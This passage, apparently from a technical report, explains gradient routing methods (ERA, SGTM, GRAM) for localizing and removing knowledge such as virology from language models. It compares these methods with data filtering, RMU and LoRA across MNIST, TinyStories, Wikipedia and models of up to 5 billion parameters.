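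Another objection is that a useful method may not teach anyone how the model works. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, distinguishes two ways to judge research: by how well it helps people understand a model and by how much it improves a chosen metric. It argues that research judged both ways tends to end up judged only on the metric, because a higher number is easier to recognize than an insight. Methods that use a model's internals also take extra work and still have to beat simpler methods that don't.

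Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks a model refuses harmful requests because of one particular direction in its activations can remove that direction and check whether the refusals stop. The prediction could fail, so this does test the explanation. But several explanations may lead to the same prediction, so passing the test doesn't show that the researcher's explanation is complete.

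*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the original aim of fully understanding networks. It argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working. Future systems will probably also look very different from current ones, so the field needs knowledge that will still apply to them. On this view, even a current frontier model is only a stand-in for the systems that matter.

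The reply also reports progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior using over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each). A newer method explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer work trained special models that are easier to interpret. One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, since no person can hold all the detail in a large model.

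### Moving up in stages

The same reply outlines a staged approach, in which making an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2, even if the technique used on GPT-1 could not scale to frontier models. Another commenter proposed fully understanding one-layer models before moving to two layers and then four. That rule could keep researchers on the smallest models for a long time, as ARC's 432-parameter network suggests.

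Testing on small models can also lead researchers to give up on a good method too early. If Anthropic's team had required its method to succeed on MNIST digits before trying language models, it might have abandoned the method, which later found features in models with billions of parameters. A failure at one stage should end a project only if there is good reason to think its cause will persist at the next.

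Each step up can change the number of parameters, the data or the task. Suppose a researcher has a training method that is meant to keep a model from learning a chosen topic. The following plan, with invented sizes, changes one thing at a time:

| Run | Parameters | Data | Topic to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | Children's stories | Forests |
| 2 | 1 billion | Children's stories | Forests |
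| 3 | 1 billion | Web text | Forests |
| 4 | 1 billion | Web text | Dangerous virology |

If the method works in run 1 and repeatedly fails in run 2, the larger size is the likely cause. If the researcher goes straight from run 1 to run 4 and the method fails, the cause could be the size, the web text, the new topic or some combination. The runs in between are most useful for diagnosing such a failure, and a success in run 4 would be just as welcome without them. Skipping them therefore makes sense when they are expensive and the researcher is fairly confident the method will work.

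Run 2 has about 33 times as many parameters as run 1 but uses the same amount of text, so it needs about 33 times the compute. If run 3 also uses 33 times as much text, it needs about 1,100 times the compute of run 1. It therefore takes less compute to find out first whether size alone breaks the method.

Changing one thing at a time can still miss problems that appear only when changes are combined. Web text might cause no trouble in a small model but break the method in a large one. Testing every combination of the two sizes, two kinds of data and two topics would take eight runs, and some would make little sense, since a 30-million-parameter model trained on children's stories has no knowledge of virology to remove. A large model trained on a small set of stories may also memorize them, a problem that neither run 1 nor run 3 has.

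A stage is a real test only if the researcher decides beforehand what result would end the project. In this example, the baseline could be data filtering, which removes the unwanted documents before training. The researcher might stop if filtering removes the topic just as thoroughly and does less damage to everything else. Both methods need fresh tuning at each model size, or one may do better only because it suits the old settings. The Google DeepMind team also sets a time limit for exploratory work. It looks for signs of success within about two weeks and recommends extending a project at most once if it still has no proxy task.

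### Questions on which the positions divide

How soon researchers should leave small models depends largely on questions that they can investigate:

- Does a method that beats its baselines on a small model keep its advantage on a larger one? If the order often reverses, a good result on a toy testbed is a poor reason to pay for a large run.
- Do results from agents in gridworlds carry over to language models that act as agents, which have far more possible actions and start with knowledge from pretraining?
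- Do mechanisms found in small networks recur in large ones? *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) quotes an earlier argument by Chris Olah and colleagues that, if mechanisms mostly don't recur across models, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that they stop changing every year.
- Does having a known right answer make up for an artificial task? An experimenter can score a method exactly on a toy problem, but the score may say little about problems that nobody designed.
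- Do trends across several model sizes predict what will happen at the next size? If they do, a series of small runs can warn researchers of a failure before they pay for a large one.

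## Gradient routing tested on MNIST and TinyStories

Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns from which data. A developer could use it to collect a model's knowledge of viruses in a small group of neurons and then delete those neurons. Deleting or switching off part of a network is called ablation. Cloud and colleagues tested the method mostly on small models. Their MNIST and TinyStories experiments are a good case for examining how much researchers can learn about a new training method from a toy testbed.

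### How gradient routing works

Each training step has two passes. The forward pass computes the output and the loss. The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts at the loss and works back through the network to calculate gradients, both for the parameters and for the numbers each layer computes. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward one. For each data point, the trainer chooses a weight for each connection in the network, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by that weight:

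routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

Here v is any number the network computes, and the sum runs over every number u computed directly from v. The last factor, ∂u/∂v, is how fast u changes with v. The mask weight α depends on the connection and on the data point. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient, and a negative α reverses its sign.

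In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask only a few layers, mostly with ones and zeros. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, this takes one line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

`act` holds the layer's outputs, and `detach()` returns the same values but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to `act`, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. The gradient passes only through the first term, so it flows where the mask is 1 and stops where the mask is 0.

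For example, suppose a network has two units. Each multiplies the input by its own parameter, and the network outputs the sum. The input is 2, the correct output is 6 and both parameters start at 1, so the network outputs 4 and the loss is (4 − 6)² = 4. In ordinary training, each parameter has a gradient of 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, and subtracting 0.05 times the gradient raises both parameters to 1.4.

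Suppose the trainer routes this data point to unit 1 with the mask (1, 0). The output is still 4, and the first parameter still rises to 1.4, but the second has a gradient of 0 and stays at 1. After more of these steps, the first parameter settles at 2, and the network gives the right answer. If the trainer then deletes unit 1, the output falls to 2, which is what unit 2 produced before training.

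### Splitting the MNIST encoding

In the MNIST experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to store the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its 32-number encoding and 5 to 9 in the other. For images of 0 to 4, they let the gradient of the reconstruction error reach only the first 16 numbers, and for images of 5 to 9, only the last 16. A single decoder rebuilt all ten digits from the full encoding.

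To test whether either half of the encoding still held information about the wrong digits, the researchers trained two extra decoders, which they called certificates. Each certificate learned to rebuild all ten digits from only one half, without affecting the encoder. If a certificate can't rebuild a 3 from the second half, that half probably contains little information about 3s.

Routing also needed an L1 penalty, which added 0.003 times the sum of the absolute values of the 32 numbers to the loss. If every number had a size of 1, the penalty would be 0.096, more than the error of a good reconstruction in this experiment (about 0.08). The masks apply only to the reconstruction error, so the penalty affects all 32 numbers for every image. When the image is a 3, the reconstruction error can't influence the last 16 numbers, and the penalty pushes them toward zero. A second, less important penalty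 discouraged correlations between the halves.

The table gives the average error of the certificate for the second half, over 20 runs of each setup.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
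| Only on 5–9, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only on 5–9, with a weaker L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and both penalties, the certificate rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same blurry image for every digit from 0 to 4. The certificate for the first half did the reverse. The results barely changed from run to run, with 90% of the errors on 0 to 4 falling between 0.31 and 0.33.

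An ordinary autoencoder doesn't split this way because different digits share strokes. The clearest example is the fifth row, where the autoencoder had trained only on 5 to 9, yet a certificate could rebuild 0 to 4 from its encoding just as accurately. So leaving digits out of the training data does not stop the encoding from representing them.

The result is less impressive given the last row, where an autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9, with an L1 penalty and no routing, also lost most of the information about 0 to 4. Someone who wanted two separate encodings could therefore train two autoencoders with the penalty. Of the setups tested, only routing separated the encodings within one network that handled all ten digits. Routing also worked, though less cleanly, when Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients from only one of the two groups of digits and strengthened the penalty.

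The split was not equally clean at all settings. The certificate did worse on the wrong digits over a wide range of settings, but the difference in the images was less striking. Most other ways of dividing the digits gave similar numbers without retuning, and Cloud and colleagues also split the encoding into ten parts. They then split the features of a larger image classifier, a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small color photographs. This split was also clear, but the classifier became significantly less accurate, and brief checks suggested that routing, not the penalty, was the cause.

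Cloud and colleagues call this separation of digits "unnatural" and say that it requires heavy regularization, meaning penalties that restrict what a network learns. One of the authors later explained, in a discussion of the paper, that image networks strongly tend to learn features shared by many classes, such as the curves common to 3s and 8s. The author did not expect larger models or datasets to change this, but thought that routing only a small fraction of the classes might. If so, the difficulty comes from the artificial task rather than the size of the network. The experiment shows that masks on gradients can determine where a network stores information, but it is little evidence of how hard this would be for kinds of knowledge that overlap less.

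### Removing forests from a story model

The TinyStories experiment is closer to a practical use. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on 400,000 stories and tried to remove what it had learned from those about trees. The forget set, the data whose influence they wanted to remove, was every story that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals. It held about 80,000 stories, or 20% of the data, including one about a man who repairs a cherry tree broken in a storm. All other stories made up the retain set, on which the model should still do well. A computer can apply this definition without error, but a story about an oak goes in the retain set if it uses none of the six words.

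They called their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA):

1. **Expand.** They added 64 new neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
2. **Route.** They trained the model from scratch on all the stories. On tokens typical of forest stories, the new neurons learned normally, but the original neurons in those layers received a weakened or reversed gradient.
3. **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons. They then repaired some of the damage by fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little further, on 64 retain stories. One or two steps were usually enough.

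The mask's strength depended on the token. For "tree", the mask weight on the original neurons was −0.75, so training pushed them away from predicting the word. "Bird", which is about four times as common in forest stories as in the others, got a milder mask, and "mom" got almost none. To check that routing was responsible for the results, Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting the extra neurons from that model had a negligible effect.

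They compared ERA with three other methods:

- **Data filtering** trains a new model from scratch without the stories labeled as forest stories.
- **Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** starts from a model trained on everything. It fine-tunes the early layers so that forest stories produce a fixed random pattern of activations, while other stories produce the same activations as before.
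- **DEMix plus ablation** gives every layer two separate MLPs, called experts. One processes only the labeled forest stories and the other processes everything else. After training, the researchers delete the forest expert.

Labels are rarely complete in practice, so Cloud and colleagues hid some of them at random and treated the unlabeled forest stories as retain stories. With half the labels hidden, for example, about 40,000 forest stories stayed in the filtered training data. The test data always had correct labels. For each method, they measured how much the loss on forest stories rose, and how much of that rise remained after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. The retraining matters because some methods only suppress knowledge, which a little training can bring back.

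Whenever some labels were missing, ERA raised the forget loss more than every other method, both before and after retraining. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a 2025 blog post, puts the increase at about 0.5 for ERA and 0.3 for filtering when half of the forest stories were labeled, and at about 0.25 and 0.15 when a quarter were labeled. An increase of 0.5 means the model typically gives the actual next token about 39% less probability, compared with 26% less for an increase of 0.3.

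DEMix failed completely when half the labels were hidden. Deleting its forest expert made the model better at forest stories. That expert had learned from only 40,000 stories, while the other expert had learned from 360,000, including 40,000 about forests.

With complete labels, ERA no longer did best. RMU produced the highest forget loss at first, but retraining on 64 stories undid most of the increase. Filtering held up best, as expected, because the filtered model had never trained on a forest story. Alexander Turner, who supervised Cloud and colleagues, said in a talk that ERA was only slightly worse than the filtered model after retraining and much better than RMU. But ERA had also made the model worse in general, which raised its loss on all stories. After correcting for this, the paper found that ERA and RMU were about equally robust, and that combining them worked better than either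 alone.

ERA's main weakness was that it hurt performance on the retain set, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. The published samples, which come from models trained on more stories, show this damage. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model continued in fluent English but treated the tree as a person, in one sample naming it Bob and sending it to the store for thread. The ERA model often wrote broken sentences, such as "So one day it got a yummy", but one of its two samples put squirrels on a branch. Two samples are limited evidence, but they suggest that ablation damaged the model's grammar while leaving some associations with trees. The ERA model was more coherent in stories unrelated to trees, though it still made occasional errors.

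A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argued that leading AI companies care so much about performance that this loss could decide whether they use routing. On this view, routing is mainly attractive when labeling all the unwanted data is impractical. The TinyStories results fit this view, since filtering worked better when every forest story was labeled.

The experiment showed that ERA could beat three reasonable baselines when random labels were missing, though the model lost some general ability. It did not show that the same settings would work elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues say that the method is sensitive to which data they route, where they route it and how strong the masks are. For instance, routing to attention heads instead of MLP neurons hurt performance on the retain set more. For a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they replaced the mask weight of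 −0.75 with one of almost zero.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

In the discussion after publication, one author guessed there was about a 40% chance that a change in the setup would make the method more stable and reduce its downsides. Without such an improvement, the author saw no point in trying it on larger models.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a change to gradient routing in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The original method masks gradients at the outputs of neurons. One problem is that gradients reach earlier layers partly by passing back through those neurons, so masking them also changes what the earlier layers learn, which can harm the model's general performance.

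The other problem is that the mask doesn't block updates to the weights that carry a neuron's output onward. In the two-unit example, suppose the network multiplies each unit's output by another adjustable weight, initially 1, before adding the results. For unit 2, that weight has a gradient of −4 × 2 = −8 even though the unit's mask is 0, because the mask comes before the weight in the network. The network can therefore store some of what it learns from the data point in the part that will be kept.

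Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), computes all gradients normally. For forget data, it then zeroes the gradients of all parameters outside the forget part. For some of the retain data, it also switches off the forget part during the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without it and ablation should do less harm.

They compared the two versions on TinyStories in English and Spanish, using a 64-million-parameter model and aiming to remove Spanish. The forget part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. SGTM had a lower loss on English and a higher loss on Spanish than the original version, whatever share of the Spanish stories lacked labels. It also removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever any labels were missing, though filtering had a lower loss on English.

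Roland and colleagues came closer to matching data filtering with their own version of gradient routing. Their 26-million-parameter SimpleStories model had a separate group of neurons for each of four topics, such as aliens. When they deleted a topic's neurons, the model performed almost the same as one that had never trained on that topic. With the neurons in place, it did as well on the topic as a model trained normally on everything. This shows that the damage in the first TinyStories experiment came at least partly from how Cloud and colleagues had applied gradient routing. The small testbed was useful because researchers could find and fix this flaw without training a large model. All the stories had labels, however, so the test doesn't show how much worse the method would do with labels missing.

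### The absorption hypothesis

ERA can remove more than filtering does, even though both methods use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation they called absorption. Routing the labeled stories to the new neurons creates features there that are useful for all forest stories. These features also help predict the unlabeled stories, which reduces the error on them and makes the model less likely to learn the same features elsewhere.

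The two-unit network shows how this could work. Suppose training has already raised unit 1's parameter to 2, so the network outputs the right answer, 6. An unlabeled copy of the same data point then produces no error and no gradient, so unit 2 learns nothing from it. In practice, labeled and unlabeled examples arrive mixed together. If they alternate from the start, beginning with a labeled one, the parameters settle at about 1.73 and 1.27. Deleting unit 1 then leaves an output of about 2.5, compared with 2 if it had been deleted before training, so unit 2 has learned a little but the deletion removes most of the learning.

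Filtering would drop the labeled copies and train both units on the unlabeled ones until the output reached 6, with nothing to delete afterwards. In a version of DEMix, only unit 2 would process the unlabeled copies. Unit 2 couldn't use anything unit 1 had learned, so its parameter would rise to 3, and it would still output 6 with unit 1 deleted. Absorption requires both parts of the network to contribute to the same prediction.

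The TinyStories results fit this account. ERA beat filtering when labels were missing. DEMix also stores forest knowledge separately but keeps its experts apart, and it did not remove that knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point to three other experiments in which routing a narrow set of data had broader effects: the model with a slot for "California", the 0.7-billion-parameter model and the gridworld agent. In the first, they routed only the word "California", but the tokens most closely aligned with the slot also included Oregon, Colorado and Texas. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because words used in similar contexts tend to have similar representations in any language model.

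The negative mask weight might also explain ERA's success. Training pushed the original neurons away from predicting words like "tree", which filtering doesn't do, and deleting the new neurons could have exposed this effect. Cloud and colleagues were worried about this. In preliminary measurements, ERA models were worse than the filtered model at predicting the unrouted tokens in forest stories, but better at predicting the routed ones. So ERA did more than suppress a list of words, although general damage to the model could also explain part of the pattern. SGTM is better evidence against the negative-weight explanation, because it sets gradients to zero without reversing them and still removed more than filtering did when labels were missing.

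Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring the size of the gradients that each example produced in different parts of the bilingual model. Unlabeled Spanish stories mainly updated the part reserved for Spanish, as expected if absorption was occurring.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, separate two effects that the original account combined. First, the features already in the forget part may reduce the error on an unlabeled example and so make every update smaller, as happens in the two-unit network. Second, a larger share of each update may go to the forget part because it already contains relevant features. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" only for the second effect and describe their evidence for it as weak. In exploratory tests on toy reinforcement-learning tasks, they did not find the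 strong separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

Either effect depends on the unlabeled examples resembling the labeled ones. They did in the first TinyStories experiment, because Cloud and colleagues hid labels at random. A real classifier would more often miss unusual or disguised examples, and features learned from obvious examples might not help predict the ones it missed. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among the questions still to be studied.

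## Whether gradient routing keeps its advantage in larger language models

On TinyStories, gradient routing removed more unwanted knowledge than data filtering did when some labels were missing, but it raised the loss on the other stories. Researchers have since tried three versions of the method on larger language models, the largest with 5 billion parameters. The newer versions kept the advantage over filtering when labels were incomplete, and they damaged the rest of the model much less. But the original version performed poorly on Wikipedia, and on more realistic text the newest version only matched a standard method that had looked weaker in some ways on children's stories.

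### Twenty virology tokens in a 0.7-billion-parameter model

For the one larger test in their 2024 paper, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "COVID", "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The tokens themselves served as labels, so nobody had to label whole documents. The forget set came from WMDP-bio, a collection of biology texts for research on removing hazardous knowledge. They used general web pages to measure the damage to the rest of the model.

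Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the forget set and by 1.94 on general text, so the damage was not yet specific to virology. Cloud and colleagues then trained the model on general text for 32 steps to repair the damage. They then retrained it on two documents from the forget set for 20 steps to see whether its knowledge of virology would return.

After all this, the loss on the forget set was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, but the loss on general text was only 0.032 higher. This means the model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability in virology texts and 3% less in general text. The gap hardly changed when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

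The test shows that routing can store knowledge of a subject largely in one place in a model 25 times the size of the TinyStories model. It doesn't show whether routing still beats filtering, because Cloud and colleagues did not train a filtered model of this size. Their attempt to recover the lost knowledge was also weak, because it used only two documents.

### Masking updates to parameters

SGTM, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, masks parameter gradients instead of activation gradients. The difference matters when one parameter feeds several neurons.

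Suppose a network multiplies its input by a shared parameter *p*, passes the result to two units that each multiply it by their own parameter, and outputs the sum. All three parameters start at 1, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, so the network's output of 4 is too low. Raising *p* raises the output through both units, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to *p* is −16. If a mask blocks the gradient at the output of unit 2, *p* receives only the gradient through unit 1, which is −8. Training then adjusts *p* as if the change would not affect unit 2's output, although it will. In a transformer, this error spreads to all the layers before the masked one.

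SGTM calculates the full gradient, then applies it only to parameters in the forget part of the network. It also reserves a forget part in every layer, while the 2024 version left some layers open to all the data.

In the 64-million-parameter test on bilingual TinyStories, SGTM did better than the 2024 version on both languages. When 1% of the Spanish stories had no label, SGTM forgot Spanish almost as thoroughly as a model never trained on it. Its English was about as good as a filtered model's at 80% of the way through training.

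Shilov and colleagues also varied the share of Spanish stories labeled as Spanish and the share of English stories mislabeled as Spanish. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering did, especially when 40 to 80% of the Spanish stories were correctly labeled. But it reduced English performance most when the labels were accurate, so a developer with very good labels would gain little from using it.

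### Leakage from 8 to 64 million parameters

Some Spanish still reaches the part of the network that remains after deletion. To measure how much, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. They then looked up how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to match the Spanish loss of the SGTM model:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs ÷ unlabeled Spanish tokens SGTM trained on

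In one run of the 64-million-parameter model, 144 million tokens of Spanish, or 20% of the total, were unlabeled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. The larger models leaked less, regardless of how much of the Spanish was unlabeled. At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40% unlabeled. The forget part worked better in the larger models even though it made up a smaller share of the network, since it had the same number of neurons in every model.

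This trend is encouraging, but part of it may come from how leakage is measured. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so if the same absolute amount of Spanish had leaked into both, measured leakage would have fallen about eightfold without any improvement in the method. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, whereas virology and ordinary medicine, for example, share many.

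### Biology in Wikipedia

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They took their labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and added no artificial errors, but the labels were still imperfect because articles about medicine or the environment can contain a lot of biology.

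The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less training compute.

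| Compute penalty | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. On biology, the SGTM model performed only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, compared with 5% for the weak filter, although the biology figures look close. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed military topics instead.

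The paper puts SGTM's loss of general knowledge, compared with an ordinary model, at 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they used the compute saved by filtering to train on more articles about other subjects. Choosing SGTM over the weak filter would therefore mean giving up general knowledge worth about 15% of a training run.

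The researchers then tried to restore each model's ability to predict biology articles by training it on an even mix of biology and other articles until it matched the ordinary model on biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The model altered with RMU after training relearned biology from text equal to about a tenth of the biology in the original training data, while the SGTM model needed about two-thirds. But a model that is worse in general may also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general loss as the SGTM model. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests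 that training had hidden some of the knowledge without fully removing it.

### Whether TinyStories ranked the versions correctly

Shilov and colleagues also ran the 2024 version on Wikipedia, where it did worse than SGTM, as it had on TinyStories. The TinyStories results therefore correctly predicted which method would do better, but they were a much weaker guide to how poorly the 2024 version would do. On TinyStories, the same approach had removed more than filtering did when labels were missing. On Wikipedia, it offered no better balance than the weak-filter model between forgetting biology and keeping everything else, and by the end of training its losses were only about as low as that model's were after 20% of its training.

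The settings may partly explain this failure. Every version reserved the same single attention head and 64 neurons in each layer, and Cloud and colleagues had warned that their method was sensitive to such choices. More tuning might have helped, but the method would have needed to improve a lot to catch up.

Another variant helps explain the difference. It masked parameter gradients like SGTM but let all the data update the weights that carry each layer's results onward. It damaged general knowledge less than SGTM did, but its balance between forgetting and keeping was worse than that of SGTM or either filter. So the researchers had to restrict which data updated those weights as well as calculate the gradients correctly. Shilov and colleagues report this comparison only for Wikipedia. The evidence that TinyStories experiments rank versions of gradient routing correctly therefore comes from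 one pair of versions, and a random guess would rank a pair correctly half the time.

### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

A developer might want to delete virology knowledge from a model for most users but let a vetted virology lab use the same model with that knowledge intact. SGTM did this poorly, because the Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before deletion. Looser masking was a better compromise, with a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after it.

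Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in 2026 to provide both. Each MLP layer has a large core, which is always on, and a small module for each restricted subject. Training works as follows:

- **On virology text**, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every batch, while the rest of the model learns from only a random share of them, typically 30 to 50%.
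- **On general text**, the core learns from every batch. On some batches, training also switches on a random module and updates it, so that the core works well with or without the modules.

After training, the developer deletes or switches off the modules a user shouldn't have. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar method, developed at about the same time, for removing many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

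### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most of their results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary baseline trained on all the data:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss

They measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps. They can then solve for the step at which the baseline reached any given loss. For example, suppose A is 20, s₀ is 0, α is 0.2 and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, so its final loss is 3.17. If a model without its virology module has a virology loss of 3.5, the baseline reached that loss after about 6,090 steps, so the compute ratio is 6,090/10,000, or about 0.61.

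A good method has a ratio near 1 on everything it should keep and a low ratio on what it should remove. Even with perfect filtering, the ratio on removed subjects doesn't fall to zero, because general text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict specialized text. The ratio resembles the compute penalty for SGTM, but Shilov and colleagues based that penalty on the final losses of models of four sizes, so a penalty of 5% is only roughly equivalent to a ratio of 0.95.

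GRAM's main setting controls how often the core learns from restricted topics. Roland and colleagues varied it in models trained on SimpleStories. The ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics when the core never learned from restricted topics, and 0.97 and 0.89 when it always did. Letting the core learn from restricted text improves the model overall but leaves it with more knowledge of the removed topics after deletion.

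### From children's stories to virology papers

In the main SimpleStories test, a 26-million-parameter model had modules for four of the 48 topics. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately trained filtered models and several methods that need less compute, including LoRA and MaxEnt. For LoRA, they trained a model on general text, froze it and then trained a small add-on for each restricted topic. For MaxEnt, they trained a finished model to make uncertain predictions on unwanted text. The last column of the table shows how much of the removed knowledge came back after retraining on a small sample.

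| Compute ratio, 26M parameters | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column. It was clearly better than LoRA on general stories, though LoRA removed more. DEMix did far worse on general stories, the text it was meant to keep, predicting them only about as well as the baseline had a quarter of the way through training.

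The next test used an 800-million-parameter model trained on realistic text, with 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. MaxEnt again failed, because retraining restored most of what it had suppressed.

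But GRAM's lead over LoRA on general text disappeared. The SimpleStories results therefore correctly predicted how GRAM would compare with filtering and MaxEnt, but not with LoRA, the strongest alternative that needs little compute. Model size may not be the reason, because the data changed too. The restricted subjects made up only 1% of the realistic data, and Roland and colleagues note that small amounts of restricted data suit LoRA. They also used a different mix of data to train LoRA's add-ons. On SimpleStories, changing this mix could raise LoRA's ratio on general stories to 0.90 but worsened performance on the kept topics, so some of GRAM's early lead probably depended on tuning. They left DEMix out of the larger test, so its failure on stories remains the only evidence against it here.

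At 800 million parameters, the GRAM model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas switching on all four LoRA add-ons made the model worse on every subject. In a blog post about the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues caution that this is a single experiment, and that they can't tell whether the two methods are equally good in general or only on this data.

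### Missing labels at 400 million parameters

All these GRAM tests had complete labels, the condition under which filtering does best. GRAM's advantage in these tests was that it needs only one training run, while filtering needs five runs to produce five models with different knowledge. This advantage disappears if only one filtered model is needed.

Roland and colleagues tested the original advantage by hiding half the labels in the realistic data and training 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general text. GRAM used all its modules to predict and learn from the unlabeled text, with no indication of which module was relevant.

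| Compute ratio, half the labels missing | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | not stated | 0.85 |

This is the best evidence that the main TinyStories result transfers. Gradient routing again removed far more than filtering when labels were missing, this time in a model 14 times as large and trained on real text, and performance on general text was only slightly worse. Roland and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the story models, that the modules absorb what the model learns from unlabeled text, but they did not test it directly.

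GRAM did not perform well in this test until the researchers shrank each module from about 10% of the size of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%. They also removed labels without regard to content, as Cloud and colleagues had done on TinyStories, so the larger test has the same weakness.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. They kept virology and removed the other restricted subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for all three methods, and retraining on a fixed sample recovered less.

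Roland and colleagues suspect that this happens because a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning grammar and common words, which it can also learn from general text. A larger model has already learned those, so more of its improvement on nuclear physics has to come from texts about nuclear physics. If so, every removal method, including plain filtering, looks weaker on a small testbed than it would on a large model.

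The ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried about what a model can help someone do would care about the absolute level.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than expected from the trend because the training code had changed. Large models use such big batches that the code has to add up gradients from several smaller batches before each update. The way it added them had weakened what the modules learned in the smaller GRAM models, and Roland and colleagues had compensated by showing them restricted text three or four times as often. They fixed the code for the 5-billion-parameter run but kept the extra text.

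In a check at 200 million parameters, the fix raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged. The problem gets worse as more small batches go into each update, so it is most serious in the largest models, where experiments are most expensive. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, so we can't tell how much chance affected their results.

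### What stayed the same between versions

The algorithm changed at every step:

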